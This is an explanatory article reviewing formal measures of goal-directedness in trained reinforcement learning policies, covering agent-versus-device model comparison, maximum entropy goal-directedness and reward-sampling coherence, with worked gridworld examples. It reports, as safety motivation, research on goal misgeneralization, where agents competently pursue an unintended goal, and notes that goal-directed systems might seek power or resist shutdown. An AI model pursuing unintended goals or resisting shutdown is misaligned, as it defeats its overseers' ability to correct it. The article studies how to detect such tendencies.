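# Applying formal goal-directedness measures to trained reinforcement learning policies

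## What a goal-directedness score for a policy is supposed to tell us

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A goal-directedness measure is a formula that takes a policy and its environment and returns a number for how well some goal explains the policy's behaviour. Researchers have proposed several such measures since 2018, mostly with the safety of AI systems in mind, but have not settled on one. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

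### A policy in a nine-square grid

In this example, a mouse starts in the bottom-left corner of a three-by-three grid, with cheese in the top-right corner. At each step the mouse moves up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it was. The mouse loses 1 point for every move and gains 10 points for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode.

This is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has states (the nine squares), actions (the four moves) and transition probabilities, which depend only on the current state and action. How the mouse got to its square makes no difference to what happens next. A reward function, also called a utility function, scores the states or outcomes, and the sum of the rewards over an episode is the return. The shortest routes here take four moves, so they bring a return of 10 − 4 = 6. A mouse that bumps into a wall once on the way gets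 5. (Many authors also shrink later rewards by a discount factor a little below 1.)

A policy for this grid is a table with a row for each of the eight squares where the mouse still has a choice and a column for each action. The uniformly random policy has 0.25 in every entry. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

Someone who knows the transitions and rewards can plan, which means computing an optimal policy by working backwards from the cheese before the mouse moves. In training, the program starts without that knowledge. It runs many episodes and shifts its policy towards whatever earned more reward. In Q-learning, a standard method, the program keeps a table of the estimated return for each action in each state and corrects an entry after each move. An arcade game whose state is a screen of pixels has far too many states for a table, so a neural network estimates the returns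 instead, and training adjusts the network's parameters.

When training ends, the parameters stop changing and the policy is frozen. If someone then moves the cheese to the bottom-right corner, the mouse still walks to the top right, because its table has rows for its own position but nothing about the cheese. The mouse may have had the goal of getting cheese, the goal of reaching the top-right corner, or only a set of habits. Its return during training would have been the same in all three cases.

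### Why alignment researchers want the number

Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced this situation in neural networks in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. This is called goal misgeneralization, where a policy keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to optimise something other than its training reward. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The experiments in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) replaced the usual training objective, maximising average return, with minimising the worst shortfall from optimal play.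 The resulting agents misgeneralised less often, but some still did.

An agent that breaks down in a new setting can cause accidents, but one that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its competence to reach arbitrarily bad states. Langosco and colleagues therefore regard the second failure as potentially more dangerous. This argument assumes that the trained system pursues a goal. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) call coherent, goal-directed behaviour a key prerequisite for the pursuit of unintended goals. If a policy is a collection of reflexes that happened to earn reward, it's much less clear why it would seek power or resist shutdown.

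Langosco and colleagues include goal-directedness in their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation. A policy meets the definition only if its reward in the new setting is low and its trajectories are more probable under a model of goal-seeking behaviour than under a model of unoptimised behaviour. Without the second condition, a policy that earned low reward because it walked into walls would also qualify.

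A high score would not show that the goal is a bad one, and a low score could mean either that the policy is weakly directed at the goal or that it is bad at reaching it. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, walk to a marked square in grids of various sizes. The share of optimal moves fell as the grids grew and the walls became denser, probably because the model got worse at finding the way, not because it was less committed to the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) corrects for this by comparing a system's actual performance with what its capabilities would allow. A score of 1 means full use of those capabilities and 0 means random performance, so a less capable system doing its best can still score 1. Most measures for reinforcement learning policies are simpler. They allow for mistakes, but mistakes lower the score.

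### Which goal, and whether there is one

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an older line of research, addresses a related problem by inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. If the mouse goes to the top-right corner a hundred times, an IRL algorithm can return a reward function with a high value there. IRL assumes that the mouse is optimising something, at least roughly. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices* that this leaves open whether the system is an agent at all. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, between IRL's problem of finding which goal a system is optimising and their own aim of measuring the extent to which it optimises any goal.

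Finding a reward function that fits a policy doesn't show how goal-directed the policy is, because one always exists. Any deterministic policy for the mouse is optimal under a reward function that gives 1 point for the action the policy takes in each square and 0 for every other action.

The usual solution is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and predicts its behaviour from those. Dennett holds that we may ascribe goals to a system where doing so helps us predict it, so we have to compare the goal-based prediction with some other way of predicting the same behaviour. Orseau and colleagues discuss three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly give the parabola of a falling stone, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case,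 since "start heating when it's cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is entirely reactive, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot, while a mechanical description of the network is an enormous list of weights.

On this view, goal-directedness comes in degrees and doesn't depend on a system's internal workings. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, considers the stance increasingly useful for AI agents. Levine adds that the reflex against anthropomorphising machines should be answered with definitions of goal and belief precise enough to measure a system's goals or lack of them.

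Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. They argue that a score captures the fit between a system and a formal model, and that the modeller chooses the model. Someone has to decide which candidate goals to test, such as winning a tennis match or winning it by a certain margin. Rajcic and Søgaard seem to be right about this, and Orseau and colleagues also say that goal-directedness is relative to the observer. Scores can still be useful, but a policy's score depends on the environment, the set of candidate goals and the rival model, so comparing two scores is risky when any of these differ.

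### Prediction in numbers

To say that a goal "helps predict" behaviour, we need a forecast derived from the goal and a way to measure its accuracy. MacDermott and colleagues use an example with only two actions. A mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, sees cheese on one side, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1.

A forecast that the mouse always goes for the cheese would be wrong one time in five. The soft-optimal rule is more forgiving. It gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

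P(action) = exp(β × value of the action) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all actions

The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the rule chooses each action with equal probability, and as β grows the probability of choosing the better action approaches 1. A negative β favours the worse action. When there are many steps, an action's value must also include what happens in later steps.

The mark is the log-probability: the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast put on what the mouse actually did. A forecast that was certain and right scores 0. A fifty-fifty forecast scores −0.69 whatever happens, and a forecast that put 0.018 on the actual move scores −4.0. The unit is the nat. Averaged over the mouse's real behaviour, the marks come out like this:

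| β | Forecast probability of going to the cheese | Average log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 0.69 (log 2) | 0.80 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | −0.53 |
| 2 | 0.98 | −0.82 |

The best forecast matches the mouse's real error rate. At β = 2, the rule predicts that the mouse will almost never make a mistake, so the mistakes it does make lower the forecast's score below that of a coin flip.

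Entropy is the average unpredictability of a choice. For this mouse it is −(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 0.50 nats, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip and 0 for a mouse that never errs. No forecast can score higher on average than minus the entropy, which here is −0.50. The mouse's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the 0.19 nats by which the best soft-optimal forecast beats the coin flip.

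The soft-optimal policy is used because it has the highest entropy of all the policies that achieve a given expected utility, so it builds in the fewest further assumptions about the mouse. The main alternative is the epsilon-greedy policy, which takes the best action except with probability epsilon, when it acts at random. The two policies behave differently when some mistakes are worse than others. For example, if three actions are worth 1, 0.9 and −5, an epsilon-greedy policy picks the second-best action and the disastrous one equally often, while a soft-optimal policy with β = 1 picks the three actions about 52%, 47% and 0.1% of the time.

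### Four families of measure

Model comparison, from Orseau and colleagues, compares a collection of goal-seeking models with a collection of reactive ones to calculate the probability that the system is an agent rather than a device. Xu and Rivera count reward functions, rating a policy by how much more likely it is to result from drawing a reward function at random and solving for it than from drawing a policy at random. Maximum entropy prediction, from MacDermott and colleagues, extends the calculation above to many steps and to goals that nobody has specified in advance.

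*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses causal intervention instead of prediction. It defines an agent roughly as a system that would switch to another policy if its actions affected the world differently. A frozen policy can't adapt, so it is generally not an agent by this definition, though the training process that produced it is. This conflicts sharply with the predictive measures, since a frozen policy that always takes the uniquely best action has the highest possible MEG but would still not normally count as an agent.

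### Where the test policies came from

The policies used to test a goal-directedness formula can come from four sources. An experimenter can steer an object through a chosen sequence of moves, or a planner can compute a policy from the known rules of the environment. Training can also produce a policy, stored either in a table or in the parameters of a neural network.

Scoring steered and planned policies tests the formula. If someone computes the best route to the cheese and the measure then gives a high score for cheese-seeking, the result confirms the arithmetic but provides no evidence about what training produces. A learned table does provide evidence about training, but only in environments small enough to list every state, while the safety argument is about neural networks.

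Most of the founding papers report only the checks. In the experiments of Orseau and colleagues, the experimenter made a yellow triangle follow a sequence of moves around a gridworld with coloured balloons. MacDermott and colleagues scored optimal and epsilon-greedy policies in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. These policies count as planned cases because they are defined by optimality, not by training. The experiment did use a neural network, but to represent the candidate utility function, not the policy. Kenton and colleagues worked through diagrams and assumed that each agent adopts an optimal decision rule, so they had no trained policy either.

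Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 random MDPs with ten states each, solved half of them with a planner and gave the other half random policies. They then trained Q-learning tables on Taxi, a small game about picking up and dropping off a passenger, with 500 states and 6 actions. Finally, they fine-tuned Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B in several ways and tried to tell the resulting networks apart by their internal activations rather than their behavior.

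The CoinRun agents are neural network policies trained on pixels. Langosco and colleagues hypothesised that these agents' goal was to move right, and supported this with further behavioural tests, but they used a gridworld to compute the agent and device probabilities from their definition.

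## Comparing a goal-seeking model with a reactive model of the same behaviour

The agent and device probabilities in that definition come from Orseau and colleagues, who compare two models of the same recorded behaviour. One treats the system as a device, whose next action follows from its recent inputs and outputs by some rule. The other treats it as an agent, whose next action is usually the best one for some goal. Each model assigns a probability to the actions the system took, and Bayes' rule converts these into the probabilities that the system is a device or an agent.

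### The two mixtures

An observer rarely knows which rule or which goal to test, so each side of the comparison is a mixture, a weighted average over many candidates:

M_device = sum over devices d of: weight of d × P(actions | d)

M_agent = sum over goals u of: weight of u × P(actions | u)

The weights in each mixture add up to 1. Orseau and colleagues give the two mixtures a prior probability of one half each and assume that nothing else could have produced the behaviour. Bayes' rule then gives:

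P(agent | trajectory) = M_agent ÷ (M_agent + M_device)

The agents are epsilon-greedy. They choose evenly among equally good actions, and a mistake always means one of the other actions. The observer doesn't know ε, so the formula averages over every value from 0 to 1. If the system took a best action on K out of T steps, the average comes to:

P(actions | u) = product of the tie factors ÷ [(T + 1) × number of ways to choose K steps out of T]

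The tie factor for a step is 1 divided by the number of best actions if the system took a best action, and 1 divided by the number of other actions if it didn't.

Orseau and colleagues tried this out in their balloon gridworld, which has walls and a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon in fixed places. The yellow triangle moves up, down, left or right. The four candidate goals are the four balloons, with a reward of 1 for reaching the chosen one. A device's action depends only on the kind of cell in front of it (wall, empty or one of the four colours) and on its own last action. That makes 24 contexts and more than 10^14 deterministic rules. The device mixture also allows for noise, and it amounts to learning a habit for each context as the record goes on:

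P(next action) = (times the system took it in this context + 1) ÷ (times the context has come up + 4)

The mouse example from the three-by-three grid can be worked out by hand. Suppose the mouse walks up, up, right, right to the cheese, and the cheese is the only candidate goal. All four contexts are new (counting "no move yet" as one), so the device mixture gives each move a probability of 1/4 and the whole route 1/256. For the agent mixture, up and right are equally good on the first two moves, so each of those moves contributes a factor of 1/2. All four moves are among the best available, so the remaining factor is 1 ÷ (4 + 1) = 1/5. The agent mixture therefore gives the route a probability of 1/4 × 1/5 = 1/20, and P(agent) = (1/20) ÷ (1/20 + 1/256) = 0.93.

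The device mixture does worse here because it spreads its probability over many rules, most of which predict different behaviour. Neither formula explicitly penalises complexity.

### Results in the gridworld

The published figures are negative log-likelihoods in nats, so lower is better. The odds in the last column follow from the difference between the two figures.

| Behaviour of the triangle | Device | Agent | Odds |
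|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for device |

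For the straight run the difference is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85 nats. The agent mixture therefore made the trajectory e^6.85, or about 944, times as probable as the device mixture did. With equal priors, P(agent) = 944 ÷ 945, or 99.9%. (For wall-following, Orseau and colleagues print a log posterior of 17.24, which doesn't match the gap of 25.46 between their own likelihoods. The verdict is the same either way.)

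The habit formula explains the circling result. Repeating a tight loop of four moves for 25 steps produces each of four contexts six or seven times. By the sixth visit, the forecast for the usual move has risen from 25% to 67%, and the formula's total score is about 18 nats. No balloon accounts for the loop, so the agent mixture scores slightly worse than the 34.7 nats of a forecaster that gives every move 25%.

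The same forecaster would score 100 × log 4 = 138.6 nats on the random walk, which is better than both mixtures. So neither model explains the walk, yet the posterior for "device" is 92%, because the formula divides all the probability between these two models. A posterior from this method means little without the two likelihoods and the score of a uniform guess.

Since the experimenters steered the triangle, the table is only a check that the formula sorts known cases sensibly, not evidence about trained policies.

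### How the verdict depends on the permitted agents

In another trajectory, the triangle heads for one balloon but turns round before reaching it and goes to the green one. The device mixture scores 64.5 nats. An agent mixture in which each agent keeps one goal throughout scores 92.1 nats, because half the journey looks like a long string of mistakes whichever balloon the observer picks as the goal. On these figures, the odds are about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device.

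Orseau and colleagues then allow agents to switch goals. The new mixture gives a switch at step t a probability of 1/(t + 1). The penalty is small when no switch happens, at most about 4.6 nats over 100 steps. For the same moves by the triangle, allowing switches lowers the agent score to 30.3 and makes the odds roughly 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent.

The switching model is plausible, since people do change goals halfway, but the observer added it after deciding what sort of behaviour ought to count as goal-directed. With enough freedom to switch, an agent model could fit almost any wandering path, and only the prior's penalty on each switch guards against this. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that whether a system counts as an agent depends on prior commitments, which the paper calls a reference frame, and that the choice among these frames is arbitrary.

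The treatment of ties between actions also affects the comparison, and more data can make the problem worse. Suppose the mouse keeps repeating the route up, up, right, right. The device mixture soon predicts this route well, so each further run adds less to its log loss. The agent mixture still assigns equal probability to "up" and "right" on the first two moves, so every run adds another 2 × log 2 = 1.39 nats to its log loss.

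| Identical runs | Device (nats) | Agent (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| 18 | 28.8 | 29.2 |
| 50 | 40.2 | 74.6 |

The mouse is probably an agent after one run but probably a device from the eighteenth run on, even though it has taken a shortest route to the cheese every time. This would matter for trained policies, because a frozen Q-learning table that always takes the highest entry breaks ties the same way each time. A long record of optimal play in an open grid would therefore be evidence against its being an agent. The problem is smaller in a maze, because few steps have ties and short reactive rules stop working.

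### When a device can be any program

Choosing the classes of devices and goals by hand is open to the criticism that the observer's choice determines the result. Orseau and colleagues therefore also describe a version that uses Solomonoff's universal prior, which includes every computable device. A device whose shortest description is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ. If one of these devices describes the system correctly, the total log-loss of the weighted mixture exceeds that device's by at most ℓ × log 2 nats, however long the record. For a 100-bit description, this limit is about 69 nats, which is negligible over a long enough trajectory.

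This comparison is limited because "every computable device" includes programs that plan. One such program is an interpreter that reads a description of a goal, works out the best actions and outputs them. If the interpreter takes c bits, every agent also appears among the devices with a description c bits longer, so M_device can never fall below 2^−c × M_agent. The odds in favour of an agent therefore can't exceed 2^c to 1. With a 20-bit interpreter, the maximum is about a million to one, however many times the system has reached its goal. The value of c depends on the programming language, and a language with a built-in planner would make it tiny.

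A speed prior, which also penalises a program for its running time, weakens this effect because planning is slow. But the agent side of the formula has no penalty for planning time, so the comparison may now be biased towards treating everything as an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest weighting a goal of ℓ bits by 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ. They offer the factor of two only as an example, and it penalises sensible goals as well as contrived ones. Their experiments use neither universal version.

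Contrived goals are a problem because every deterministic policy is the unique optimum for some combination of a goal and a believed environment, as *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves. The proof in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) constructs an environment that offers a 3/4 chance of success at every step as long as the system does exactly what the chosen policy would do. After one deviation, success becomes impossible. The chosen policy is therefore certain to succeed eventually, while any other policy might deviate before succeeding.

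McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and a challenge for the Bayesian approach, since no special kind of behaviour identifies agents. The weights partly answer this challenge, because a goal that amounts to "do exactly what this policy does" has to contain a description of the policy and so has no advantage over the corresponding device. Only the prior then separates agents from devices, and McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework has no way to rank one attribution above another. They also regard the mechanical and goal-based descriptions as two explanations of one system, whereas the equal priors treat them as competing hypotheses.

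### A single choice and a rock in a pipe

Kenton and colleagues object that the method fails when a system has very few possible behaviours, because a description that is already as short as possible cannot be compressed. The mouse in the corridor that goes to the cheese 80% of the time is an example. The device mixture averages over every possible probability of turning towards the cheese, and the agent mixture averages over every possible ε. With only two actions, these averages are the same, so P(agent) stays at exactly 0.5 regardless of the number of trials. The same mouse had a maximum entropy score of 0.19 nats, because that measure compares the goal with a coin flip rather than with a learned habit.

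Moving the cheese helps distinguish an agent from a device. Suppose it lies on each side in 50 of 100 trials and the mouse always finds it. A device needs two habits, one for each side, so the device mixture gives the record a probability of (1/51)². The agent mixture needs only one goal and gives it 1/101, so the odds are about 26 to 1 for an agent. The objection therefore holds for a simple choice in a fixed setting but is much weaker when the setting varies.

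Kenton and colleagues' other objection is that a system can be optimal by accident. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but it isn't trying to do anything. Suppose an observer assumes the rock has four possible moves, one of which is staying still, and lists "minimise the flow" among four candidate goals. After 100 motionless steps, M_agent is about 1/404. M_device is about 1/177,000, because the device mixture has to learn which of the four moves to expect. The formula therefore gives odds of about 440 to 1 that the rock is an agent.

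A better prior fixes this case. If the observer gives 1% of the device weight to the rule "never move", the odds become 4 to 1 for a device. A universal prior would have a similar effect, since "never move" is a very short program. But this works only because the rock's behaviour is so simple. If a complicated mechanism happened to produce optimal behaviour, the observer would still favour a short goal over a long list of rules, and could not tell from the record that the behaviour was optimal by accident. Kenton and colleagues would instead change the environment and see whether the system adapts.

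### Later work on learned behaviour

No published study appears to have scored a trained neural network policy with these two mixtures. Xu and Rivera come closest, having applied a modified version to trained Q-learning tables, with results they call inconclusive. They use Bayes' rule in the same way but replace the device mixture with policies drawn uniformly at random, which they describe as a rough approximation and less elegant than the original. A random policy is a much weaker alternative than a set of learned habits, so their version could make a wall-follower look goal-directed when the original would class it as a device.

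Recent work on language models mostly leaves out the comparison with a reactive model. Arghal and colleagues measure how far a model's action frequencies in a gridworld diverge from those of an optimal policy, and *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* uses the model's own capabilities as the benchmark. Neither method would show whether a simple reactive rule predicts the same moves.

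There has been more progress on the device side. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ROTE, a method in which a language model writes many short Python programs that might explain a record of behaviour. ROTE then weights each program by its prior and its fit to the record, allowing for occasional errors much as an epsilon-greedy model does. The researchers tested it on ten hand-written agents in a gridworld, on a simulated household robot controlled by a language model, and on human players. ROTE predicted actions up to 50% more accurately than competing methods, including one that infers beliefs and goals. The gridworld agents were themselves programs, which favours ROTE, but it also did better on the household robot.

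This result only partly favours devices over agents. Some of the hand-written agents search for a route to every green block, and one of the programs that ROTE inferred for the robot amounts to "bring the toys to the chairs", which is as much a goal as a routine. The interpreter problem therefore arises in practice, because once the reactive class is rich enough to predict well, it contains goal-seekers.

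Orseau and colleagues also proposed comparing their verdicts with human judgements. *Mental inference* describes how people attribute minds as a Bayesian choice between models. Its participants could accurately judge an agent's mental capacities from a few seconds of video, but they did not judge whether they were watching an agent or a device.

Applying the original method to agents like the CoinRun ones would require two things that were easy to get in the balloon gridworld. First, the observer would need the best actions for every candidate goal in every state the policy visits. In a maze with four balloons, this means solving four small MDPs. Second, the observer would need a class of reactive rules that take a screen of pixels as input, and the policy network is itself such a rule.

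## Asking how many reward functions a policy is optimal for

Xu and Rivera imagine drawing a reward function at random, solving the environment for it and writing down the resulting policy. Some policies would come up often because they are optimal for many reward functions, and others would hardly ever come up. A policy counts as goal-directed if this procedure produces it more often than filling in the policy table at random would. The measure requires neither a list of candidate goals nor a class of reactive rules.

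Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024) introduced this definition in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, where they call the property coherence. Since every policy is optimal for some reward function, they ask what share of reward functions would produce the policy rather than whether one exists.

### Three ways to draw a policy

Uniform policy sampling (UPS) chooses an action for each state at random, with every action equally likely. Uniform reward sampling (URS) draws a reward between −1 and 1 for every transition and then takes a near-optimal policy for those rewards. Uniform sparsity sampling (USS) draws rewards for only some of the transitions, leaves the others at or near zero, and again takes a near-optimal policy. The basic score is a ratio:

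G(π) = P(π | URS) ÷ P(π | UPS)

The same formula works with USS in the numerator and either UPS or URS in the denominator. The ratio of USS to URS measures how sparse a policy's likely goals are, given that the policy already looks optimal for some reward function.

Xu and Rivera use sparsity as a stand-in for simplicity because they want to keep convoluted reward functions from explaining a policy's behaviour. A reward function with nonzero values on three transitions is shorter to write down than one with forty separate numbers. The stand-in is imperfect, since "1 point in every even-numbered state" is a short description of a reward function that isn't sparse.

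If the samplers produced only exact optima, a trained policy with 499 perfect actions and one mistake could score zero. Xu and Rivera therefore include near-optimal policies by also drawing a random amount of error and counting policies that fall short of the optimum by that amount.

### Two states and four policies

Suppose an environment has two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "switch". Each state has a random reward, which the agent collects whenever it is there. The best policy is to go to the state with the higher reward and stay there. A and B are equally likely to have the higher reward, so the policy of going to A and the policy of going to B are each optimal with probability 1/2. UPS, by contrast, gives each of the four possible policies a probability of 1/4.

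| Policy | P under URS | P under UPS | G | G with rewards on transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A and remain | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1.42 |
| Go to B and remain | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1.42 |
| Never move | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1.17 |

The last column covers the case where the four transitions (A to A, A to B, B to A and B to B) have independent random rewards and the agent hardly discounts the future. The "always move" policy is then optimal whenever the average reward for the two crossings is higher than the reward for staying in either state, which has probability 7/24. This policy gets an above-average score with transition rewards, which the paper's definition uses, but the lowest possible score with state rewards, which the Taxi experiment uses.

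The scores in each column average 1 in any environment, because UPS gives every policy the same probability. G therefore ranks a policy against all other possible policies for the same environment. It doesn't measure how well the policy serves its own goal. With transition rewards, an agent that shuttles between A and B may be collecting the most reward possible, yet it scores lower than an agent that stays in A, because shuttling is optimal for fewer reward functions.

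The score also depends on how patient the agent is. If the agent cares only about the next reward, each of the four policies is optimal for exactly a quarter of all transition reward functions, so all four score 1. Xu and Rivera give what they call a loose argument that short-sighted policies will generally score low. In this small case, the score can't distinguish short-sighted optimisation from random choice.

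### Turning the ratio into a classifier's output

An environment with ten states and four actions has 4^10, or about a million, deterministic policies. Taxi, with 500 states and six actions, has about 10^389. Nobody could estimate P(π | URS) by drawing policies and counting how often a particular one appears.

Xu and Rivera estimate the reverse probability instead. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, draws a policy by URS if it lands heads and by UPS if it lands tails, and shows only the policy to an observer. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin landed heads is:

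p = ½ P(π | URS) ÷ [½ P(π | URS) + ½ P(π | UPS)]

The probability of tails, 1 − p, has the same denominator with ½ P(π | UPS) on top. Dividing one by the other cancels the denominator and the halves:

p ÷ (1 − p) = P(π | URS) ÷ P(π | UPS) = G(π)

So a classifier that predicts which sampler produced a policy also gives an estimate of G. For the policy "go to A and remain", the correct p is (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3, so G = 2/3 ÷ 1/3 = 2, as in the table. A classifier that can't tell the samplers apart gives p = 0.5 and G = 1.

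The algebra is exact, but it assumes a perfect classifier. A real classifier is trained on a small sample of policies and generalises from features they share, such as how often they stay put. It therefore estimates G for policies with those features, and two very different policies with the same features get the same score. If random policies are easy to recognise, p also clusters near 0 and 1, where tiny errors in p become huge errors in G. Xu and Rivera suggest splitting the comparison into steps, since USS/UPS equals (USS/URS) × (URS/UPS).

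### Environments with ten states

Xu, Ngo and Soto first tried the method on the 10,000 random ten-state environments, where half the policies came from a planner and half were random. The agent had four actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Transitions were deterministic, and each state had at least one self-loop, an action that left the agent where it was. The planner used sparse random rewards, but the classifier received only the policy and the environment.

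The classifier's inputs included the raw policy table with the transition matrix, the number of steps before the policy entered a repeating loop, the length of that loop, the number of states directly reachable from those the policy visited, and the states in which the policy took a self-loop. Self-loops were the most predictive feature, followed by the number of reachable states and then the number of steps before the repeating loop. Combining features raised accuracy by only about 1 to 4 percentage points. A small neural network did not do significantly better than logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability.

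Policies with fewer self-loops and more states within reach were more likely to have come from a reward function. Xu and Rivera, who report the same experiment, connect this with work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which found that optimal policies in many environments tend to keep their options open, a form of power-seeking. The difference in self-loops has a simpler explanation. On average, a random policy takes a self-loop in at least a quarter of the states, or 2.5 of the ten. An optimal policy needs only one good state to stop in, and from most other states it should move toward that one. An agent pursuing a single reward would show the same pattern without any tendency to keep its options open.

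The classifier for USS against URS failed. Xu, Ngo and Soto found that the two samplers produced very similar results in these environments. This is understandable, because they drew the number of rewarded transitions uniformly from 1 to 40, so a typical "sparse" reward function covered about half of the transitions. If the two samplers produce nearly the same policies, the correct value of G is close to 1 for almost every policy, and no classifier could do much better than guessing. Xu, Ngo and Soto were a little surprised by the failure, because the classifiers for the other two ratios had worked, and they thought a more complicated environment or a better classifier might help.

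The method also had trouble in environments with less structure. The researchers drew random transition probabilities for every action, sampled 10,000 reward functions and solved for each. The most common optimal policy came up between one and three times, even when the rewards were made sparser. They concluded that the optimal policies were spread roughly uniformly over all possible policies. The result was similar but slightly weaker when each action led to a single random state. If their conclusion is right, G is about 1 for every policy, so it can't distinguish a perfect optimiser from a randomly chosen policy.

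But 10,000 draws are too few to establish this firmly. If these environments also had about a million possible policies, the most common policy would appear about twice under a uniform distribution. If instead a tenth of the policies shared all the probability, and so had a G of 10, the most common one would usually still appear only three times. The result rules out a small group of dominant policies, but not moderate differences in G.

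### Fifty learned tables of each kind

Xu and Rivera use Taxi as their test on policies produced by reinforcement learning. Planning would have worked there too, but they treat the game as a setting where researchers have to train policies. They used Q-learning to train 50 tables on sparse reward functions (USS) and 50 on dense ones (URS), for 10,000 episodes each. The dense functions gave each of the 500 states a random reward, while the sparse ones gave random rewards to five states (1%) and kept the rest close to zero. From each table, they took the policy that always chooses the action with the highest estimated return.

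Here they compared USS with URS and left out random policies, so that both groups had been trained. Otherwise the classifier might have learned to recognise traces of Q-learning, whatever the goal. They also withheld the estimated returns, which were much smaller in the tables with sparse rewards and would have revealed which group a policy belonged to. For the same reason, they improved the policies in half of the training data with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates many possible continuations before each move.

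The classifiers were graph convolutional networks, neural networks that here took as input a graph of the game's states and the actions linking them. The better ones reached a test loss below 0.2. If this is the usual cross-entropy loss, assigning 50% to each label gives a loss of 0.69, and a loss of 0.2 means a probability of roughly 82% on the correct label. The cutoff for the group of about 40 classifiers used in later tests was a loss of 0.6, which would mean a probability of about 55%.

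So the learned policies showed recognisable signs of the kind of reward that had produced them. To find out whether the classifiers had learned to detect anything like goal-directedness, Xu and Rivera tested them on policies from outside the training set.

The first policies tested were trained on Taxi's normal reward, which gives 20 points for delivering the passenger, deducts 10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off, and otherwise deducts 1 point per step. This reward is fairly sparse, but the classifiers put the policies firmly in the dense group. Xu and Rivera tentatively suggest that this is because a taxi can deliver its passenger only once, whereas an agent with a randomly placed reward can stay at the reward and collect it repeatedly. The classifiers seem to have learned to associate sparse rewards with staying in one place.

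Adding tree search to the Taxi policies made little difference to the ratings, except that the classifiers were less confident. Xu and Rivera had expected search to raise the score, since it is a standard example of goal-directed computation. They also took policies that stayed in place in some states and replaced "stay" with a random move with 50% probability. The classifiers rated the modified policies even more strongly as URS than the originals, which surprised the researchers.

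In the comparison of URS with UPS, a high rating means that a policy is goal-directed. Xu and Rivera trained the Taxi tables for only ten episodes to avoid numerical problems, and the ratings still strongly favoured URS. Under the game's default limit of 200 steps per episode, ten episodes allow at most 2,000 updates to a table with 3,000 entries. A policy at that stage has barely begun to learn the game, so the high rating can't reflect skilled pursuit of a goal.

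### The scrambled taxis

In the most informative test, Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 of the 500 actions in each Taxi policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The damaged policies should have scored lower than the intact ones, but they scored about the same.

Xu and Rivera then swapped actions in pairs throughout the damaged policies. In Taxi, this turns every "south" into "north" and every "east" into "west", and vice versa, so the taxi drives away from where it was going. Picking up and dropping off are also swapped, but both usually leave the taxi where it is, so a policy that stayed in a state still stayed there. The ratings did not change, which Xu and Rivera took as strong evidence that the classifiers were measuring something like how often a policy stays put.

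Xu and Rivera had based the damage on a definition by John Wentworth, under which a policy is coherent in the long term if some assignment of values to states explains all of its choices without any immediate rewards. A policy that goes round in circles fails this test. They wondered whether the definition was at fault, so they tracked how far a Q-table departed from it during training, and found that the gap grew. But they measured the gap as the difference between an entry and the discounted value of the best next entry. In a fully trained table, this difference equals the immediate reward. A table that starts with zeros everywhere has no gap, so successful training on Taxi has to increase it. Whether or not Wentworth's definition is sound, the classifiers' scores stay the same when a taxi reverses direction, so they don't detect where the taxi is trying to go.

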